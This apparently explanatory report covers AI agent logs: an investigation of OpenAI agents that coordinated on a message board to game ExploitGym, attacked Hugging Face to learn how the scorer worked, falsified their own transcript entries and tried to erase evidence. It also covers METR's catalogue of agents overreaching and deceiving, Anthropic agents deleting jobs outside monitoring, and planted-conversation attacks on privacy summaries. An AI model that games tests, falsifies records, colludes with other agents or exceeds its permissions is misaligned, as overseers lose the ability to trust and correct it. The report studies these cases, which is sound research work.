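OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators would have understood the attack much less well if they had stopped there.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | Test of completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million | None |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | All 1.2 million entries | Found the authors of 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
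| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million entries | Found the authors of 99 of 100 random messages |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which is why they amount to only about 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

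On the second visit, the investigators found a way to check how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts therefore covered only about 30% of the activity.

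For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, collecting the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July in which either of the two models had accessed the message board. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. For six more, they found the agent but not the action, usually because part of the agent's transcript was missing. They could not trace the last message at all.

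This is good evidence that few agents were missing, but with one failure in a sample of 100 messages, the true share of messages from missing agents could still be as high as about 5%. The test also can't detect an agent that joined the attack without ever posting on the board. METR estimates that the transcripts include only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts have gaps or end too early.

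The investigators could run this test only because they had two separate records of the same events. Researchers studying customer logs could sometimes do the same. A booking site, for example, keeps its own list of cancellations, so a researcher could pick 100 that came from a travel company's AI agent and check whether each appears in the logs the AI company shared.

The fuller data changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. They had seen the same name repeatedly in the messages and assumed it referred to a phase of a large project. On the third visit, they learned that it usually referred to a single agent that had been organising the work of hundreds of others. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of what had happened, and of what the agents were trying to do, "shifted greatly" on that visit.

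### What the transcripts added

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that until the investigation, people believed one or two agents carried out the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) admits to a similar mistake, having assumed that a few agents got out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers, and that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks.

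ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the flaw in the software cannot be used to reach the flag, which is the answer to the task. The transcripts suggest that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and that some discovered they could leave each other messages. Within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, according to a summary that Greenblatt (2026) published under the report's title. They could then produce the right answer to any task.

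The agents had read the article describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check instead of submitting the flag they had. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so submitting the flag would have earned them full marks at once. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about how the scorer worked.

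Without the chains of thought, it would have been very hard to tell that the agents were looking for details of the scorer rather than for answers. Hugging Face could see that somebody was copying its private data, but an agent would do much the same things in either case. A company that thought its agents were stealing answers would guard them more closely, which would have done little to prevent the copying because the agents already had the answers.

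The evidence that interest in the scorer motivated the agents is reasonably strong, but the exact proportions are uncertain. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, since an agent might want to read other agents' attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. Jackson and Ford, writing the day after the report came out, still described the attack as an attempt to get the answers.

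Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task but continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

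Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which Cotra had not expected either. The transcripts do not show where this tendency came from. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain situations, but the agreement did not cover training.

Outsiders also cannot calculate how common the misbehaviour was. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents but withheld the exact number. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6% of a total of 20,000, but just over 1% of 90,000. The investigators received transcripts only from agents that had accessed the board, so they could not study those that met an impossible task and gave up honestly. They could, however, calculate how many of the agents already on the board joined the attack. Of 533 that were active there around that time and had arrived at least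 four hours before it began, more than 90% took part.

### Agents that altered their own records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that an agent falsified to show a different action from the one it took. The falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and seldom showed interest in deceiving people. But a person who reads one of these transcripts sees the same false entry the scorer would have seen.

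Cotra recalls that the team discovered this only on the second-to-last day. An earlier search for deception had missed it. The figure of 96 is probably too low, because the later search also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR cannot rule out subtler changes, which would be designed to be harder to find. It thinks them unlikely, because if any agent had managed an undetectable change, others should have left behind half-successful attempts. The investigators found only crude tests. The argument is sensible, but it relies on searches that had already missed simpler cases.

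Other agents wanted to delete evidence after the event. The investigators saw none succeed by 13 July. But OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed the messages, since they had little reason to.

These findings weaken one of the main advantages of AI logs over trial data, which is that a log can record exactly what an agent did. A patient in a trial can lie to the doctor but normally cannot rewrite the case report form, whereas an agent with enough access to the computer it runs on may be able to change the record of its own behaviour. OpenAI stated that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of removals, but an honest company can still hand over a record that its agents have falsified. Outsiders therefore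 need to ask which system made the record and whether the agent had access to it. If a second record were kept where the agent had no access, they could compare the two.

METR searched for agents trying to manipulate their own chains of thought to deceive the scorer and found none, even though the agents expected the scorer to read the rest of the transcript. This is some reason to trust the account of their motives, though agents that expected a reader to examine their reasoning might be less open.

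### Why the investigators used AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or about 100 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If the transcripts averaged that length, reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, about 100 times as long as reading every case report form from Study 329.

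The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 12 types of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, they ran a screen, an automatic first pass that flags records for closer reading. Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. More Sol agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up their findings. The investigators read the passages that seemed most important.

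OpenAI at first limited the team to processing 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts came to 2.6 billion tokens, reading them all once would have taken over an hour at the first limit and less than seven minutes at the second. The $400,000 of credits works out at roughly $300 per transcript, though the team also spent some of it on the message board and on analyses it later replaced.

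Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several of the screens. METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

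Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's account did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first Sol agent had made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

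The investigators were also cautious because Sol had taken part in the attack. Around 5% of the agents involved were copies of Sol, and they had cooperated with the others in work they knew to be forbidden. METR could not rule out that Sol lied in its analysis, or that reading about cooperation between agents made it more inclined to protect them. The investigators noticed no lies but doubted that they would have caught them. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

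Some findings are much less exposed to this problem than others. The investigators measured the size of the message board by sorting a copy of the files with fixed text patterns. They traced 93 messages to exact actions, and anyone with the data could check those matches. They had to estimate the times of individual actions, but the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes for the 20 actions whose true times OpenAI supplied. By contrast, the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends heavily on Sol's judgement of what counts as deception, so Sol's sympathy for the agents would distort this finding most.

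A model from a different company could have repeated the most sensitive searches. It might have shared some of Sol's weaknesses, but it would have had no copies of itself to protect. OpenAI would presumably have had to let a competitor's model read its raw chains of thought, and might well have refused unless the model ran on OpenAI's own computers.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

The Hugging Face investigation covers one incident at one company. METR had already collected shorter accounts of many more incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions.

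| Source | Incidents | Where they happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 | Testing |
| Anthropic's system cards (reports on new models) | 21 | Mostly real use, METR believes |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Mostly real use, METR believes |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 | Not given |

"Real use" may include work by the companies' own staff, so these incidents did not necessarily involve customers. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It had the full transcripts of its own tests, but only a brief description from the company for many of the public cases, which makes those cases harder to judge.

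METR scored each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within its task. At higher levels it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the highest it resists people investigating it or trying to shut it down.

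Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each level. Seven of the 44 incidents came from Opus 4.7's system card, so the model was helping to assess its own conduct, as Sol did at OpenAI, though Opus 4.7 had less influence.

The catalogue shows what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but nobody can calculate a rate from it. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its tests and included only those that seemed most interesting. Almost half the incidents came from Anthropic's documents, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. Companies may also have incidents they have not yet noticed. Anthropic found one of its own while gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

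In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have misled the user even if they had looked more closely. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. That conclusion is less reassuring after July, when agents in OpenAI's test falsified entries in their own transcripts and the investigators' first search for deception missed the falsifications.

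## Can logs be shared without exposing the people in them?

AI companies can share logs in ways that make it hard to identify users, but the methods that hide people best also hide harms that affect only a few users. Deleting names is not enough, because free text contains many other clues to who wrote it. The best compromise is probably to give outsiders privacy-protected counts first, then let a few approved readers see the raw text of selected conversations.

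### Why removing names is not enough

A statistician can de-identify trial data one column at a time and delete the free text, as the Liverpool team did, but whoever prepares a chat log has to keep most of the text and find every revealing phrase in it.

Re-identification means working out who a record is about, often by matching it to information from another source. Suppose an AI company removes the name and account number from the log in which an agent cancelled a customer's flight as well as the hotel in Lisbon. The log still contains two cancellations a few seconds apart, and someone at the booking site could look up who made them.

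A reader can infer a lot about the writer of a log even without a second list to match it against. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, labelled 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information and about 8,000 as containing account credentials.

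The researchers used the same model to remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked it to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the messages that remained. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's guesses for each group that were correct with the share of that group's members it found.

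| Trait | Llama's score | Score for always guessing the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When Llama settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the person's messages.

The country score may partly reflect incomplete cleaning. The article's introduction describes removing the names of people and places, but its methods section describes using the name-finding software only to audit what users disclosed, and only in English. The Brazilians were also easy to place because of their Portuguese. Llama misclassified about half the women as men and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. Knowing that a user is a Nigerian man is also far from enough to name him.

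But a combination of traits can identify a person. Someone who already knows that a colleague is a nurse in her thirties with a sick father might recognise her in a log that never names her. Newer models can probably infer more than Llama 3.3. Zaman and Garimella conclude that anyone who shares such logs should keep them in controlled environments and make researchers sign contracts that forbid re-identification.

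### Secure analysis environments

Many British secure analysis environments follow a framework called the Five Safes. *The Need for Fully-Effective Federated Analytics of Data Sources for Clinical Trials* (Fabiane, Love and colleagues) lists these as safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. Removing names contributes only to safe data. The other four limit what the data is used for, who reads it, where they read it, and what they can take out.

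A secure analysis environment lets analysts read whole conversations, so they can see more than under any of the other main protections. It would stop them from copying conversations in bulk to their own computers, but they could still recognise someone they know in a conversation they read.

Checking what leaves the environment is also harder for logs than for trials. Staff can check a table of trial averages for any group so small that it might identify a patient. But the best evidence that a model misbehaved is often a quotation, which may include the user's own words. Researchers could paraphrase it, but then readers would have to trust the paraphrase.

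If every AI company insisted on its own environment, researchers could combine only summary results from each. Fabiane and colleagues simulated this by splitting trial datasets into as many as 25 parts. For yes-or-no outcomes, the split analysis needed less than 10% more participants to be equally precise. For the time until an event, such as a cancer returning, the analysis of one dataset needed 91% more participants when the data was split into 25 parts. Only a handful of companies run the leading AI models, so the loss of precision should be small for common behaviour. It could be larger for rare behaviour, which these simulations did not cover.

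### Clio: summaries in place of transcripts

Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets an analyst study conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*.

First, a small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar answers together. It discards any group with too few conversations or separate accounts. A larger model then reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work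 down to something like "writing a dark comedy".

The size of the minimum group matters a great deal. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, give 50 conversations as an example.

If someone asks Claude to cancel a hotel in Lisbon and keep the flight for her sister's wedding, Clio might reduce this to "change a travel booking" and add it to a group of several hundred similar requests. The analyst sees the group's title, description and size. If Claude cancelled the flight instead, the analyst would not learn of it unless one of the set questions covered mistakes.

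Tamkin and colleagues tested the protections on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how private each piece of text was. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final group descriptions contained any. The model had rated 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples correctly.

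In 2026, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the public text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to find out why.

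Not being able to read the conversations is a serious problem for anyone counting misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that, if asked what Claude did wrong, Claude will find some fault, however trivial, in every conversation. Researchers can make this less likely by allowing the answer "nothing notable", but they still can't read a few of the reported failures to check whether they are real.

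### Attacks on the summaries

The simplest leak occurs when a summary quotes a user. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped them by topic. Summaries that quoted examples exposed a planted phrase in 50 of the 52 groups that contained one. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and blanking out suspicious text stopped all the leaks, but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. However, Mehta had designed the text filter to recognise phrases like the planted ones, and real secrets are less predictable.

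Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical conversations with about 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. The attacker could plant conversations, get the target's conversation grouped with them, and make the group's summary reveal the disease.

With Claude models running the copy, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for an AI model that guessed from the known facts alone. A more cautious version, which named a disease only when it appeared in a summary, named one for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Qwen, a family of Chinese models, it named one for 65% and was almost always right. Across all the models tested, Clio's final privacy check approved all 163 summaries that had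 given away a disease, and gave more than half of them its best privacy score.

The attack became much less effective as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for only 2% of targets when the system used Claude models. Annamalai and colleagues consider this a serious breach, because an attacker could be confident about those few people.

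Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations. Enough of the planted conversations would also have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic, end up in the same group as the target and pass both automatic and human review. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They failed, although they did link one group to a popular open-source program.

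Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test their attack, because the specialists worked from finished results and could not plant conversations. They also argue that opening the tool to outside researchers lets more people know a study's design in advance. To guard against malicious researchers, Anthropic reviews each design and tries it on WildChat first, but it considered this threat separately from planted conversations.

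Anthropic's argument is the stronger one on attacks against a particular person. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 copies to expect 49 in the sample. The target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, and planting more copies would not improve those odds. But this protection comes from the random sampling, so a study that examined every conversation to look for rare harms would lose it.

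### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on AI models following instructions to leave out private details. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The idea is to add random noise to a result so that nobody can tell from it whether any one person's record was in the data.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one record. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

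Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, adding or removing Ana's conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. Someone who was 50% sure that her conversation was in the data could become at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

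Urania, a system from Google, applies this to chat logs. Like Clio, it groups conversations by meaning, but it adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group and again when it counts the conversations in it. If the noisy count is below a cut-off, Urania skips the group. For the other groups, a language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone, so it cannot quote a conversation.

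An analyst therefore sees only a short description based on a few general words. Sometimes it describes a topic that nobody discussed, because Urania gives random keywords to any empty group that noise pushes above the cut-off.

Google researchers have used Urania to summarise real requests for creating and editing images. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), they report that evaluators preferred its summaries to ones made without the privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues, citing the original tests, say that Urania covers substantially fewer topics. Both could be true, since a summary of a common topic can read well even if the system has dropped less common ones.

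They also tried their attack on Urania with ε at 25 and 50, values so high that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. With Claude models running the system, the share of the attack's answers that were correct still fell from 100% on Clio to 65% on Urania at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack, so an independent test would be worthwhile.

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, but many people have hundreds. If ε is 0.5 for each conversation, someone with ten conversations gets the equivalent of ε = 5, and the factor rises from 1.65 to 148. The company could make the guarantee cover all of a user's conversations together, but it would have to add more noise or limit how many conversations it used from each person.

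Another difficulty is that existing methods usually release each attribute separately, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several of them. An analyst might learn roughly how many agents deleted files and how many falsely reported success, but not how many did both.

### How these protections hide rare harms

Suppose an agent deletes the files of three users, and the company releases the number of affected users with ε = 0.5. A standard method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 1/ε, or 2, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8, almost as large as the true count of three. The released number has an 11% chance of being zero or less. If nobody had lost any files, it would have the same chance of being three or more.

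| ε | Most that one person can change the odds | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that three appears as zero or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 14.1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.8 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.7 | 0.1% |

No kind of noise can solve this problem if ε is 0.5 for each person, because removing three people can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65 × 1.65 × 1.65, or about 4.5. No result can therefore be strong evidence that three people were harmed rather than none. If the agent had deleted the files of 3,000 users, the same noise would hardly matter.

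Searching for many kinds of harm at once is even harder. If a company released noisy counts for 1,000 kinds of misbehaviour that never happened, about 110 of them would appear to have happened at least three times.

A minimum group size can hide the three users completely. Clio would discard a group of three, or add the conversations to a larger group about managing files, and that group's description might not mention the deletions. With a minimum of 50, anything that happens less than once in 5,000 conversations cannot appear as a separate group in a sample of 250,000. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of Claude conversations. At that rate, such a sample would contain about 45 of these conversations, just below the minimum.

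Researchers can sometimes work out a hidden number from the published ones. If every conversation must have low, medium or high frustration, and the published shares are 70% low and 29% medium, the remaining 1% must be high. Anthropic does not regard this as a breach of privacy unless it exposes someone. But it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, partly because of the Imperial audit. The larger minimums will hide more rare behaviour.

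Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events. When Anthropic's staff use it to look for people abusing Claude, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see those results.

### Counts first, then text

Outsiders could use a similar arrangement. The company would screen its full logs for, say, agents that deleted files without permission, and release a noisy count. A few approved readers would then open the flagged conversations in a secure environment and check whether the deletions were real. If the screen flagged 500 conversations out of a million, nobody outside the company would see the other 999,500.

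Anthropic's staff already work this way on human misuse. When a group of conversations in Clio looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read them. In one case they found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, although no conversation broke the rules on its own.

If readers can ask for the text only when the first stage produces a high noisy count, they will miss a case where only three users lost their files. They should therefore be able to open flagged conversations whatever the count, and to ask for more when an incident report suggests a problem. They would also need some unflagged conversations to find out what the screen had missed.

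The noise protects nobody in the second stage, because the readers see what real people wrote. Those people's privacy then depends on the contract, the secure environment and the small number of readers. This is a real loss of privacy, but a much smaller one than if every researcher could read every conversation.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In a copyright case, a court has compelled OpenAI to share ChatGPT logs on a large scale. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company for training ChatGPT on their articles, which they say it sometimes reproduces. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, a summary of Bloomberg Law's reporting, they first asked for 120 million conversations as evidence and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

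OpenAI later proposed to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI argued that producing all of them would invade its users' privacy, since most were unrelated to the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

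Wang considered the full sample relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. The conversations that do not reproduce an article are also needed to calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces one. Law360 quotes Wang's view that existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification of all 20 million" logs protected users' privacy. Stein added that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

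OpenAI said in a statement that the plaintiffs can search the logs but cannot copy or print anything that is not directly relevant (Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

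OpenAI's proposal resembled staged access, but OpenAI would have run the search and its opponents would have had to trust the result. Researchers looking for misbehaviour would face the same problem if a company decided which conversations were relevant. An independent party could run the search instead, or the researchers could test the company's search on a random sample.

The case is good evidence that a company can prepare millions of conversations for outsiders when a court orders it, but weaker evidence that doing so is safe. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that readers could still infer much about users after names were carefully removed, so users depend heavily on the court's restrictions. A judge can punish a lawyer who breaks those restrictions, while a university researcher would usually be bound only by a contract. The case is also about copying, and lawyers who find other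 harmful replies may not be free to publish them.

### Consent and business secrets

The ChatGPT users had no say in this. In May 2025 Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025)). Conversations that users believed they had erased could therefore still exist.

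Anthropic's pilot was more careful with some users than others. For METR's study of Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic took conversations only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic describes no such condition for the ordinary chats that Stanford and Oxford studied. Its privacy policy allows it to analyse conversations in aggregate, but few users would take that as permission for outsiders to read their chats.

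When a harm is rare, a company could ask the affected users whether approved researchers may read their logs. If an agent has deleted three users' files, for example, asking all three would not take long. They might well agree, since they have an interest in finding out what went wrong. The company would still have to remove information about other people, such as colleagues whose emails the agent had read.

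Shared logs can also expose business customers' secrets. Anthropic counts it as a privacy harm if someone links a recognisable company to its unannounced product plans, and it left all business and API customers out of the pilot. The exclusion protects these customers, but it also leaves out agents that handle customer records or company software, whose mistakes can be very expensive.

Annamalai and colleagues also tested whether their attack could extract business secrets. They wrote 100 fake requests to build an app, each containing a company's name and an API key, which works like a password for software. The attack recovered the key from 56 of them. Each request included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, so this was an easy case, but people do paste keys into programming conversations.

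### The security of outside custodians

Anyone who stores logs may fail to keep them secure. METR (2026), which holds confidential information from several AI companies, disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, in March 2026, attackers got into a researcher's cloud computer through a badly secured app and stole a key to public AI models. They used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks before METR noticed. The theft did not stand out because heavy usage and strange error messages were normal at METR.

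The second incident came closer to exposing sensitive records. In May, hackers were systematically probing METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR's website for viewing transcripts had a flaw that could let outsiders access unpublished test results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included some data from confidential models. METR took the site down when it learned of the attackers, then put it back up a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher later found the flaw and told METR.

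METR believes nobody accessed the sensitive data, because the attackers only touched the faulty part of the site in passing and apparently never discovered the flaw. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. The records were outputs from AI models, not customers' conversations, but the same mistakes could have exposed a database of chats.

An outside organisation can avoid most of this risk by not keeping a copy. In Anthropic's pilot, the raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, and approved readers could work there too. The company already has the logs, so this creates fewer new places they could be stolen from. But the company could cut off the researchers' access, unless the contract forbids it or an independent body runs the environment.

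## How does the choice of what is shared or reported distort the findings?

Outsiders mostly learn about AI misbehaviour that did obvious damage or that a company chose to describe. They are therefore likely to underestimate how much misbehaviour there is and overestimate the share that is severe. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how likely each event was to reach them, but outsiders do not know those probabilities, and events from some customers have no chance of reaching them. The best remedy is probably to give outsiders a complete list of runs and let them draw their own random sample.

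### How a harmful event drops out

Suppose the agent that cancelled a customer's flight along with the Lisbon hotel makes the same mistake for many other customers. An outsider learns of a cancellation only if the company recorded it, kept the record, noticed the mistake, took it seriously and agreed to release the record. The best-documented failures at these steps come from companies' internal use and tests, but customer logs go through similar steps.

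Some events never enter a log. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks and outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had only read confidential files, probably nobody would have noticed.

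Some business customers have contracts that keep their data out of the logs, and these customers are unlikely to be typical. A hospital has more reason to ask for such a contract than someone planning a holiday, so the missing logs may include many of the most serious mistakes.

When logs are deleted on a schedule, misbehaviour that is discovered late may leave no record to study. Anthropic's earliest case of unauthorised internet access happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, as Casar complained in September. Anthropic still had the transcript, which came from a test. If it had been a customer's log under a 30-day deletion rule, it would have been deleted about two months before anyone looked, unless an automated system had flagged it.

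Even records that are kept may never be reviewed. Anthropic uses AI monitors to check its own staff's use of its models, but they examine only 0.2% of some kinds of traffic. At that rate, a behaviour would have to occur about 350 times for the monitors to have an even chance of examining one instance. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in traffic with this level of coverage. A second filter then removes false alarms before staff read about 50 runs a week. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

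A company may also notice an event and decide it is not worth reporting. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered this similar to cases it had already disclosed. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI may have sincerely thought the case added little, but anyone estimating how often such incidents happen needs to know about the repeats.

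Finally, a company can withhold an event it considers important. Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the August report with internal documents. The model criticised Anthropic for removing an entire incident, which it judged to be among the most informative about how well the models are aligned. Anthropic called the criticism fair but still left the incident out. Readers know about the incident only because Anthropic published the model's review.

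### 133 million exchanges without flags

The August report also disclosed a much larger gap. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers to provide human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that stop these workers from getting help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

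The same setting stopped Anthropic from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged. A researcher who asked for every flagged exchange from these platforms would have received nothing, and might have concluded that nobody had tried anything dangerous. The exchanges came from contractors rather than customers, and the filters screen for human misuse, but a fault like this could just as easily hide a model's own misbehaviour.

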